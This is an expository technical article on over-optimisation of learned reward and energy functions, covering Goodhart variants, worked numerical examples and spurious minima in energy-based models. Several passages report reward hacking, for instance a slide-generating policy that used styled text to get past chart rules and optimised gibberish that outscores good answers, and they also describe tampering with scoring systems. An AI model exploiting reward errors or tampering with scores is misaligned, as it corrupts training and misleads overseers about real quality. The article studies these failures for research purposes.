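# Over-optimisation of learned reward and energy functions

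## Learned objectives and the optimisers that use them

Machine-learning developers seldom know how to write down what makes a summary faithful or a picture attractive, so they fit a function to examples or human judgements. They then run an optimiser, which is any procedure that searches for outputs that score well on that function. The outputs usually get better at first, but if the search goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the quality it stands for falls. This failure is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it.

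The learned function is typically a reward model or an energy-based model (EBM). A reward model is a network, usually trained on comparisons, that scores the quality of an output. An EBM assigns each input a number called its energy, where low energy means high probability.

### Training a reward model

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A labeller, human or machine, reads a prompt and two responses, a and b, and marks the better one. The reward model r gives each response a number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, turns the difference between the numbers into a predicted preference:

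P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 for response a raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' choices probable under this formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeller's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences. Each pair's effect on the network is weighted by one minus that probability. The weight is 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by a margin of 3 and 0.95 for a pair ranked incorrectly by the same margin, so training concentrates on close and misranked pairs.

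For text, r is usually a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which replaces a pretrained model's next-word prediction layer with a linear layer that converts the final hidden state into one number. These models have from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Before comparing their reward models, Gao and colleagues had to shift each one so that the starting model's outputs scored zero on average. Giving each response a single number also forces a consistent ranking, so if labellers prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores fits their choices. Real preferences violate both the assumption that only score differences matter and the assumption that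 preferences are transitive, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), so some error is present before optimisation begins.

### Policies, drift and search

A policy is the model whose outputs are scored. If a language model answers a certain question curtly 90% of the time and in detail 10% of the time, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are its policy for that question. The reference policy is the model before optimisation, so it keeps those probabilities even if training changes the model's to 0.55 and 0.45.

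KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its reference probability, averaged over the outputs of the new policy. In the example, the divergence is about 0.41 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 2.3 nats for a policy that always answered in detail.

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, a user sees the draft that the reward model ranks first out of four. The language model's parameters do not change, but the distribution of selected outputs still drifts from the reference policy by log n − (n − 1)/n nats. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine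 Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the expression as an upper bound, which is exact when the rewards vary continuously.

Other optimisers follow the gradient, the list of rates at which a score changes as each of its inputs changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises an image's reward by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. A small step along the gradient raises the reward more than an equally small step in any other direction. Text consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts, so reinforcement learning on language models normally adjusts the policy's parameters. The training program samples responses, scores them, and changes the parameters to make the better-scoring responses more probable.

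### Reading a reward as a negative energy

An energy function E also returns one number per input, but low values are the good ones. It defines a probability distribution:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z, the partition function, is the sum or integral of exp(−E(x)) over every possible input, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. An image with energy 1 is about 7.4 times as probable as an image with energy 3, because exp(2) is about 7.4. This comparison does not require Z, which is practically impossible to compute for inputs as large as images. The minima of the energy are the most probable states (*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, 2026). Almost any regression network can serve as E, whereas models whose probabilities are easy to calculate are restricted in form (*How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, 2021). Fitting E to data without computing Z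 requires special methods, which can leave false minima in the energy.

Setting r = −E turns an energy into a reward. Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the Bradley-Terry formula by exp(r(a)) gives exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), which is the energy-based distribution over two responses.

The correspondence also covers what happens when someone optimises the reward. Developers who train a policy with reinforcement learning commonly maximise the average reward minus a penalty, a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, set out the solution for a prompt x and a response y. Changing the sign and dividing by β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β. Up to a constant, that quantity is the KL divergence between the policy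 π and a reweighted version of the reference policy π_ref. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This is an energy-based model in which r/β is the negative energy and the reference policy is the base distribution. The result follows from the objective alone, regardless of the training algorithm, although a real training run may stop well short of it.

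If the curt answer in the earlier example has a reward of 0 and the detailed one a reward of 2, the optimal policy with β = 1 answers in detail 45 per cent of the time. Lowering β alone raises this to 86 per cent at β = 0.5 and 99.7 per cent at β = 0.25. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why reward training can produce behavioural changes that look sudden. Dai and Du show that best-of-n also samples from a distribution of this form, with the reward replaced by the logarithm of its quantile (its rank among the reference policy's outputs) and β set to 1/(n − 1). Drawing more samples therefore acts like lowering β.

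Although a reward can be read as a negative energy (r = −E), a reward model does not model the probability of text. Its training data rank responses to a prompt, and its loss does not measure how probable a response is. In the formula for π*, that information comes from the reference policy. A nonsense string with a high reward can stay rare if π_ref gives it a low enough probability and β is not too small. Sign conventions also differ. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the distribution as exp(f(x))/Z, so a high f is good. Under either convention, the danger is a spurious optimum, an input with a high learned reward or low learned energy but a poor true value.

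### The proxy and what it stands for

The proxy reward is the learned score that the optimiser optimises. The gold reward is the score that represents the true objective in an experiment. If a school wants essays that its teachers would rate highly, but grades them with a program trained on a thousand marked essays, the program's mark is the proxy reward and the teachers' mark is the gold reward.

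Gold rewards from people are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses, marked the response in each pair with the higher gold score, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score at every stage, which rose and later fell. This design makes the true objective easy to measure, but the objective is itself a learned function that differs from human opinion.

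All such set-ups face a change of distribution. Developers fit the function on outputs from one source, such as an early model, and test it on more outputs from that source. The optimiser then selects outputs that score highly, and these differ from the outputs used for fitting. Developers cannot collect them beforehand, because the selection depends on the function's scores, including its errors. Early in optimisation, high-scoring outputs are also good. Under stronger optimisation, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the policy produces kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score.

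Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a wider family of failures, some of which have other causes, such as the exploitation of a faulty hand-written rule. For example, *CogEvol* (2026) covers the training of a model to generate teaching materials. The reward for slides gave a weight of 0.6 to a vision-language model's judgement and 0.4 to hand-written rules, some of which checked the geometry of charts. The policy began to use styled text to imitate charts, and the chart rules did not apply to this text. The developers added a penalty for these imitations, and the rules went through five versions, each closing the latest loophole. An engineer can read such a rule and see what it omits, whereas a reward model's mistakes are spread across its parameters and usually come to light only when someone finds an output that triggers one.

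Tampering with the scoring system also differs from over-optimisation. A policy that tampers changes the tests, logs or tools through which the score reaches the training program, so even a perfect scoring function would give no protection. Over-optimisation requires only the ability to produce outputs and have them scored. A single run can be open to more than one of these problems. The *CogEvol* system took 60 per cent of its slide reward from a learned judge, which left it open to over-optimisation as well as to loopholes in its rules.

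### Where training still uses learned scores

Programs that check answers have replaced learned scores for some tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, treats rule-based verifiers and test cases as sufficient for tasks that are easy to verify. Learned scores are used for most other tasks, and even for some where answers are definitely right or wrong. In an experiment in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), model-based verifiers for science and mathematics gave results 2.0 per cent better on average than a standard rule-based checker over 450 steps of reinforcement learning.

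Bradley-Terry preference reward models are still used in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes conversational characters built on language models, starts from Llama 3.1 70B and trains one model to score single responses and another to compare two responses. The first model's scores guide reinforcement learning, and the second model is used to check the first. *GLM-5* (2026) combines hand-written rules with outcome reward models, which score a finished response, and generative reward models, which are language models prompted or trained to act as judges. The paper describes the generative models as harder to exploit but noisier.

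DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models from the post-training of DeepSeek-V4 and used a generative reward model instead, with the same network producing and judging the answers. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but the judge is still a learned function, and the policy still trains against it. Step 3.5 Flash also uses a generative judge, which is trained with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss and then compares each response with a fixed reference response.

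Rubric graders score an output on several separate criteria. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that predict how an agent's environment will respond. A language model graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The developers mixed this score with binary rule-based checks in a ratio of nine to one, and they credit the checks with reducing reward hacking.

Process reward models score partial solutions, such as the first few lines of a proof, so they can steer a search before it finishes. According to Dai and Du, when the final check is simply right or wrong, a perfect process reward model would compute the probability, up to a constant factor, that the generator will complete the solution correctly from that point. In practice, a network estimates this value. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe Euphonium, a method that adds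 the gradient of a process reward model to each step by which a generator turns noise into video. Training converged 1.66 times as fast.

For still images, the usual scorers are networks such as PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, which estimate how much people would like a picture. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that apply reinforcement learning to image, video and other generators, and they consider visual reward models especially prone to exploitation. The same scorers often serve as benchmarks. One method in the survey, DenseGRPO, raised PickScore from 22.5 to 23.1. When the same scorer is used for both training and benchmarking, such an increase measures proxy reward but not gold reward.

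## Why optimisation finds the errors in a learned function

A reward model's training loss depends only on the scores it gives to the responses in its training data. Two models that give those responses the same scores have the same loss, however differently they score other responses, so training may produce either one. A held-out test set from the same source rarely distinguishes them.

Curves that fit the same data can differ widely outside the range of that data. Suppose the data give a function's value at eleven points, 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Adding the product x(x − 0.1)(x − 0.2)…(x − 1) to any curve that fits these values gives another curve that fits equally well, because the product is zero at every data point. The product changes the curve by less than 0.00001 between 0 and 1, so new test points in that range would not reveal the change. At x = 2, it raises the curve by about 67. Subtracting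 the product instead gives a curve that also fits the data but is about 67 lower than the original at x = 2.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. They retrained models, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, ordinary test performance stayed the same across the retrained models, but stress test results varied.

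Some faults instead come from patterns in the training data that every good model will learn. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicts the diagnosis in such images, so retraining with a new seed would reproduce the fault. An underspecified training procedure, by contrast, can give each retrained model different faults.

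Reward models show the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed almost identically on data similar to their training data. Their scores diverged on out-of-distribution data, where models from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than models from the same run. The preference data determined how the models scored familiar responses but left their scores for unfamiliar ones partly dependent on chance differences in pretraining.

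A reward model's accuracy depends on the outputs it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of output pairs, drawn from a given distribution, that the model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy on a benchmark's fixed pairs can therefore differ from accuracy on the optimised policy's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this difference a reward-model generalisation gap, and notes that a model with high held-out accuracy can still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

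There is some evidence that test performance is more informative than this suggests. Gao and colleagues guessed that reward models with equal validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their combination of model size and data. Their best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. However, most of their data points average several training runs, which would hide differences between individual models, and all their reward models came from the GPT-3 family.

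### A straight line fitted to a curve

A learned function can also be wrong because its form is too simple. If the true reward of an output x is x − x²/4 and the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares straight line is 0.75x + 0.042. This line is 0.042 too high at both ends and 0.021 too low in the middle, and it accounts for 99.3 per cent of the variation in the true reward. The line and the true reward both rise throughout the range, so the line ranks every pair of outputs in the data correctly.

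The line has a gradient of 0.75 everywhere, so it has no maximum, and an optimiser that follows the gradient never stops by itself. If each step moves x by a tenth of the gradient, a run that starts at x = 1 passes x = 2 on its 14th step. It reaches x = 4 after 40 steps and x = 10 after 120.

| x | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.54 | −15 |

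Moving beyond the data helps at first, because the true reward rises until it peaks at x = 2. By x = 3 it has fallen back to 0.75, its value at the edge of the data. Although the line ranks every pair of outputs in the data correctly, it ranks every pair beyond x = 2 in the wrong order, because it keeps rising while the true reward falls.

The error does harm only if the optimiser can reach outputs where it occurs. Best-of-n sampling from a reference policy whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1 would pick an output close to 1, where the line is nearly right. The gradient run fails because nothing keeps it in that range.

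Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart: selection for a high proxy moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. They give two ways this can happen. In the first, "model insufficiency", the learned relationship is a simplification that works only near the data. Their machine-learning example is a low-degree polynomial fitted where the higher-order terms are small, which is the same mistake as fitting the straight line. More flexible models can avoid it if the missing terms are detectable in the data. Here they would be barely detectable. If each label carried a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the curvature estimated from a hundred labels would be less than two standard errors from zero, so a careful statistician might well keep the line.

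The other route is a "change in regime", where the relationship itself differs outside the observed region. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design speed. Someone who learned the relationship between readings and storm damage perfectly from moderate winds would still misjudge a hurricane, and more data from moderate winds would not help.

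Answer length is a plausible example for language models. Gao and colleagues suppose that longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length without limit. Past some length, extra words stop improving the answer, but the score keeps rising. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

Retraining with another seed would not expose the straight line's error, because least squares gives the same line every time. Ten such models would all give a score of 7.54 at x = 10.

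### Selecting on noise

Errors matter even when the optimiser stays among familiar outputs. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and independent noise, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 responses has an expected proxy reward of about 4.6.

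The winning response has an expected gold reward of only about 2.3, half its score, because gold reward and noise contribute to the score in the same way. It wins partly on quality and partly because noise raises its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, and they regard it as the most fundamental form of Goodhart's law because any inexact measure produces it.

When the variances differ, the larger one takes the larger share. Gao and colleagues give the general result for normally distributed gold and noise. With both means set to zero, it is

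E[gold | proxy = p] = p · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

The fraction is a shrinkage factor. It comes from the standard formula for predicting one normal variable from another, which divides their covariance by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of the gold and proxy rewards is Var(gold), because the noise is independent of the gold reward, and the variance of the proxy reward is the sum in the denominator. If the noise variance rises to 9, the factor falls to 1/10. The best of 1,000 then has an expected proxy reward of about 10.2 and an expected gold reward of about 1.0.

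The factor is always positive, so under these assumptions the expected gold reward rises with the proxy reward. Stronger selection raises both in expectation but widens the gap between them. With equal variances, going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 raises the expected proxy reward from 4.6 to about 6.0 and the expected gold reward from 2.3 to about 3.0.

This holds on average, but individual cases can differ. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-n winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold reward rose again to 0.55.

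*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In the equal-variance example, the correction is to halve every proxy score. The developer then expects 2.3 from the best of 1,000 responses and gets 2.3 on average. But halving the scores does not change their order, so the same response is still selected. A noiseless scorer would have found one worth 3.2, and rescaling the proxy scores cannot recover the difference.

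This simple model of selection describes some real experiments well. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and lets the optimiser learn about them only from pairwise comparisons. It proves that the expected gain in gold reward cannot exceed √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy. For the best of 1,000 responses, K is 5.9 and the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 that a perfect scorer achieves.

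The other limit comes from the data. With M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses relevant to any one prompt, the gain cannot exceed √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations. Doubling this limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further drift from the reference policy cannot raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992). Growth with log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic forms, but growth in direct proportion to M fitted poorly (0.571). The theory limits how much an optimiser can gain but does not explain why gold reward should decline.

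### When the gold reward falls

Yet the gold score does decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on a model trained on rubric scores for medical questions and tested on a different medical benchmark. Gold and proxy scores rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2 per cent. By step 600 the proxy had reached 72 per cent and gold had fallen to about 28 per cent. On science questions, gold fell 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues point out that normal, independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so at least one of those assumptions must be false.

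One possibility is that the errors grow away from the data. Suppose 99 per cent of responses behave as before, with gold and noise each of variance 1. The remaining 1 per cent look unlike anything in the training data. They are all poor, with a gold reward of −2, and the reward model scores them erratically: its errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4. The scores are right on average for both groups. Selecting responses above a given proxy score has these results:

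| Proxy reward above | Share of unfamiliar responses | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 67% | −0.4 |
| 6 | 95% | −1.8 |

A familiar response must be 4.2 standard deviations above its group's average to score above 6, while an unfamiliar one needs to be only 2 above its own group's average. As selection gets stronger, it therefore goes from picking good responses to picking the reward model's worst mistakes. About one response in 4,200 scores above 6, so a developer who checked a few hundred at random would probably see none.

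Bayes' rule could correct this too, if the developer knew which responses the model scores erratically and how poor they tend to be, but learning this would require data that the training set lacks. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

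The other possibility is heavy-tailed noise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition: an error X has a heavy tail if, for every t > 0,

exp(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Power-law errors are heavy-tailed, whereas normal errors are light-tailed. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, doubling x makes such an error only eight times rarer, so a large search can still find enormous errors.

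When noise is normal, a very high score usually comes from a good response with a fairly large error, because two moderately unusual events are more probable than one extraordinary event. Heavy-tailed noise makes an ordinary response with one huge error the more likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for noise independent of the gold reward, the average gold reward of responses above a proxy threshold returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, if the noise has a sufficiently regular heavy tail and the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter. If the independent noise has a light enough tail and the gold reward has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

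If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise is normal with a variance of 3, responses with proxy rewards above 2, 4 and 10 have average gold rewards of about 0.8, 1.2 and 2.6. If the noise instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but a tail that shrinks roughly as 1/x³, the averages are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The heavy-tailed scorer does slightly better under mild selection because most of its errors are small.

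*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a compatible result with the same additive model. If the discrepancy between measure and goal is normally distributed, only a weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

These failures are easy to miss in averages. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) criticises the usual comparison of mean proxy and mean gold rewards, because means do not capture disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy more. The paper instead compares the whole distributions of the two rewards.

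Whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors is still uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. The score distributions mostly looked normal, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings, and the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the average for the language model's texts. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

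Sampling reveals little about the rarest errors, however. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that random gibberish scores badly but optimised gibberish can outscore good answers. A model that reads texts of limited length cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because there are finitely many such texts and one of them has the highest score. In practice, it matters whether errors keep growing over the range that an optimiser can search. This also affects regularisation, because heavy-tailed errors can make a KL penalty ineffective.

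If the tails are light, independence is the assumption that fails. Kwa and colleagues favour this explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They suggest that responses with large errors may tend to have low true value, because the features that inflate the score are also features that people dislike. They add that requiring the errors to average zero at every level of true value would not restore the guarantee. The table of unfamiliar responses meets that requirement, yet its gold reward still collapses. Gao and colleagues likewise expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline. Neither paper tests the explanation directly, and Kwa and colleagues allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

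## How energy-based models acquire spurious minima

Unlike a reward model's loss, an energy-based model's loss also depends on inputs outside the training data, because the model's probabilities must add up to one over all possible inputs. If the model assigns low energy to an input unlike the data, it assigns less probability to the data and the loss rises. Training can therefore correct errors on inputs outside the training data if a sampler finds them. Spurious minima survive when the sampler misses them, and new ones can form when the data are too sparse to determine where the energy should be low.

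### The training gradient

Developers often fit an EBM by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters θ that make the training data as probable as possible. Since p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, the negative logarithm of the probability of x is E(x) + log Z. The loss is the average of this quantity over the data:

loss = average of E(x) over the data + log Z

The average energy is easy to differentiate, because the inputs come from the data set and E is a network. The logarithm of Z also has a convenient derivative:

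∂ log Z / ∂θ = (1/Z) Σ exp(−E(x)) · (−∂E(x)/∂θ)

The factor exp(−E(x)) / Z is the model's own probability p(x), so the right-hand side is minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over inputs drawn from the model. The gradient of the loss is then

∂loss/∂θ = (average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's samples)

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. Each update lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of negative samples, which are inputs drawn from the model. The two effects cancel once the model's distribution matches the data. Training doesn't require computing Z, but every update needs samples from the current model.

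For images, these samples usually come from Langevin sampling, which starts from some input and repeats a small random step:

x_new = x − (ε²/2) · ∂E/∂x + ε · z

ε is the step size, and z is noise drawn afresh at each step from a normal distribution with variance 1. Because z does not depend on x, it does not affect the slope ∂E/∂x. If ε = 0.1 and the slope is 2, each step moves x downhill by 0.01 and adds a random move of about 0.1. The downhill moves add up while the random ones partly cancel, so after 100 steps on a constant slope, each has moved x by about 1. On a slope of 200, each downhill move would be ten times as large as the noise, and the sampler would behave almost like plain gradient descent.

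With enough small steps, the chain of inputs eventually visits each region in proportion to its probability under the model. This can take far more steps than a developer can practically run at every update.

### A state that the sampler never visits

Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C. A and B each make up half the data, and C never occurs. All three energies start at 0, so the model gives each input a probability of 0.33. If each input has its own adjustable energy, the gradient for that energy is the input's share of the data minus its share under the model. This is 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17 for A and for B, and 0 − 0.33 = −0.33 for C.

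One step of size 1 lowers the energies of A and B to −0.17 and raises the energy of C to 0.33. The probability of C falls from 0.33 to 0.23 after this step, to about 0.06 after ten steps, and below 0.01 after a hundred.

Now suppose the sampler moves between A and B but never visits C. Half of the negative samples are A and half are B, exactly as in the data, so every gradient is zero. The energies stay at 0 and C keeps a third of the probability. A developer who compared the average energy of the data with that of the negative samples would find no difference, just as they would if the model were perfectly trained.

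Neural networks make this worse because they do not store a separate energy for each input. An update that lowers the energies of A and B can also lower that of C if the network responds to all three in similar ways. If this leaves C at −2 and A and B at 0, C is a spurious minimum with 79 per cent of the probability. An exact sampler would draw C most of the time, and a single training step of size 1 would then cut its share to 53 per cent, whereas the sampler that never visits C would leave it at 79 per cent.

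Real samplers miss states because they move in small steps. A chain has to cross a ridge to get from one valley of the energy to another, and inputs on a ridge 10 units above the valley floor are about 22,000 times less probable than inputs on the floor. Developers save time by starting chains at training examples, a method called contrastive divergence, or by resuming them where they stopped at an earlier update. Chains that start in the valleys around the data may never leave them.

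Energy-based models had spurious minima long before they were used for images. The Hopfield network, which John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores patterns of +1s and −1s as minima of an energy. Given a damaged pattern, the network changes it to lower the energy until it reaches a stored one. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, a network of N neurons can hold about 0.14N random patterns, or 140 for 1,000 neurons. Past that limit, the patterns interfere with each other so much that none of them can be retrieved.

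Some of the network's false minima are mixtures of stored patterns. For example, setting each neuron to its majority value across three stored random patterns produces a fourth pattern that agrees with each of the three at about 75 per cent of the neurons. The three patterns therefore pull on the network equally, and their combined pull at every neuron is towards the majority value. This makes the mixture stable even though nobody stored it. Its energy is about three quarters as deep as that of a stored pattern.

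In 1983 Hopfield and two colleagues proposed unlearning as a remedy for spurious minima. It lets the network settle and then raises the energy of the state it reaches, which is the same operation as raising the energy of a negative sample. According to the thesis, unlearning takes a lot of computation and is only partly effective.

### Short runs and long runs

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found previously unnoticed spurious minima in a whole generation of image models that used standard convolutional networks as their energy functions. Sampling runs of the length used in training, often around 100 Langevin steps, gave realistic pictures. Much longer runs gave oversaturated images that looked nothing like the data but had far lower energy than any real photograph, and therefore higher probability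 under the models.

A one-dimensional example shows how training can miss this. Suppose all the data lie at x = 5 and the energy is E(x) = −wx, with a single parameter w. Each chain starts at 0 and takes 100 steps with ε = 1 and no noise, so it ends at 50w. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 50w − 5, the distance by which the chain overshoots the data. Training therefore settles at w = 0.1, where the negative samples land exactly on the data.

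However, the energy continues to fall beyond x = 5. A run of 1,000 steps ends at x = 50, where the energy is 4.5 lower than at the data, so that point is 90 times more probable under the model. Training never corrects this because no training chain gets that far. The whole region beyond the data is in the same situation as state C.

Doubling the training runs to 200 steps would not help, because w would settle at 0.05 and the chains would still stop at 5. Nijkamp and colleagues observed the same behaviour in networks trained with chains that start from random noise and take steps with little or no noise. Training adjusted the slope of each network's energy until a chain's steps together covered the average distance from a noise image to a real one. The chains travelled in almost straight lines, and allowing more steps made each step shorter.

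Chains that start from the data fail differently when there is too little noise. Without noise, each step goes downhill, so every chain ends at a lower energy than the image it started from. The updates keep raising the energy of these end points and lowering the energy of the data, and the easiest way to remove the difference is to flatten the energy everywhere. Nijkamp and colleagues saw the energy shrink towards a constant. They suggest that earlier developers avoided this collapse with additions such as occasionally restarting chains from noise, without recognising why they worked.

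Their own remedy changed the sampler and the optimiser but used essentially the same algorithm:

| | Short-run training | Convergent training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each chain | Random noise | Where that chain last stopped |
| Langevin steps per update | 100 | 500 |
| Step size ε | 1 | 0.015 |
| Noise in each step | None | Yes |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.0001 | Plain stochastic gradient descent, learning rate 0.0005 |
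| Long-run samples | Oversaturated | Realistic |

The noise matters most, because random steps keep pushing a sampling chain away from realistic images and only a sufficiently steep energy can bring it back. If the valley around the data is too shallow, the negative samples leave it, and the next update raises the energy where they went. The step size has to match the standard deviation of the data in the direction where the data vary least. For small images with pixel values between −1 and 1, this was about 0.015, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture.

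Resuming the chains made the method computationally practical. Nijkamp and colleagues kept a bank of 10,000 images, which began as noise, and advanced 100 of them at each update. Restarting the chains from noise every time would have taken about 20,000 steps per update instead of 500. The team also replaced Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, because it seemed to interfere with learning a realistic long-run distribution.

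In two-dimensional tests with a known true distribution, the short-run samples reproduced it well even though the learned energy was badly wrong, concentrating probability in a few sharp peaks. A short-run model can therefore generate good images if sampling stops after the same number of steps as in training. But the error in the energy will affect anyone who uses it as a score or searches for its minimum.

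The convergent models may still have spurious minima. Langevin chains rarely cross between distant valleys, even in long runs, and Nijkamp and colleagues accept chains as approximately converged without such crossings. Their long runs are good evidence about the valleys that the chains occupied, but can't rule out spurious minima in valleys that no chain entered.

### Noise in a small data set

Even a perfect sampler cannot make up for poor data. In *A Theoretical Framework For Overfitting In Energy-based Modeling*, Catania, Decelle and colleagues (2025) removed the sampling problem by studying a Gaussian model, for which they could calculate the negative-sample term exactly. Its energy is E(x) = ½ xᵀJx, where the matrix J determines how steeply the energy rises in each direction.

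They split the data into modes, which are directions along which the inputs vary independently of one another. A photograph's overall brightness might be a strong mode, with a large variance, and a faint texture a weak one. If c is the variance of a mode in the training sample, the steepness J of the energy along that mode changes during training according to

dJ/dt = 1/J − c

with time in units set by the learning rate. The term 1/J is the model's variance along the mode, so this is again a comparison of model and data. Training ends at J = 1/c, and the time it takes to settle is proportional to 1/c². A mode with a variance of 10 therefore settles 10,000 times faster than one with a variance of 0.1.

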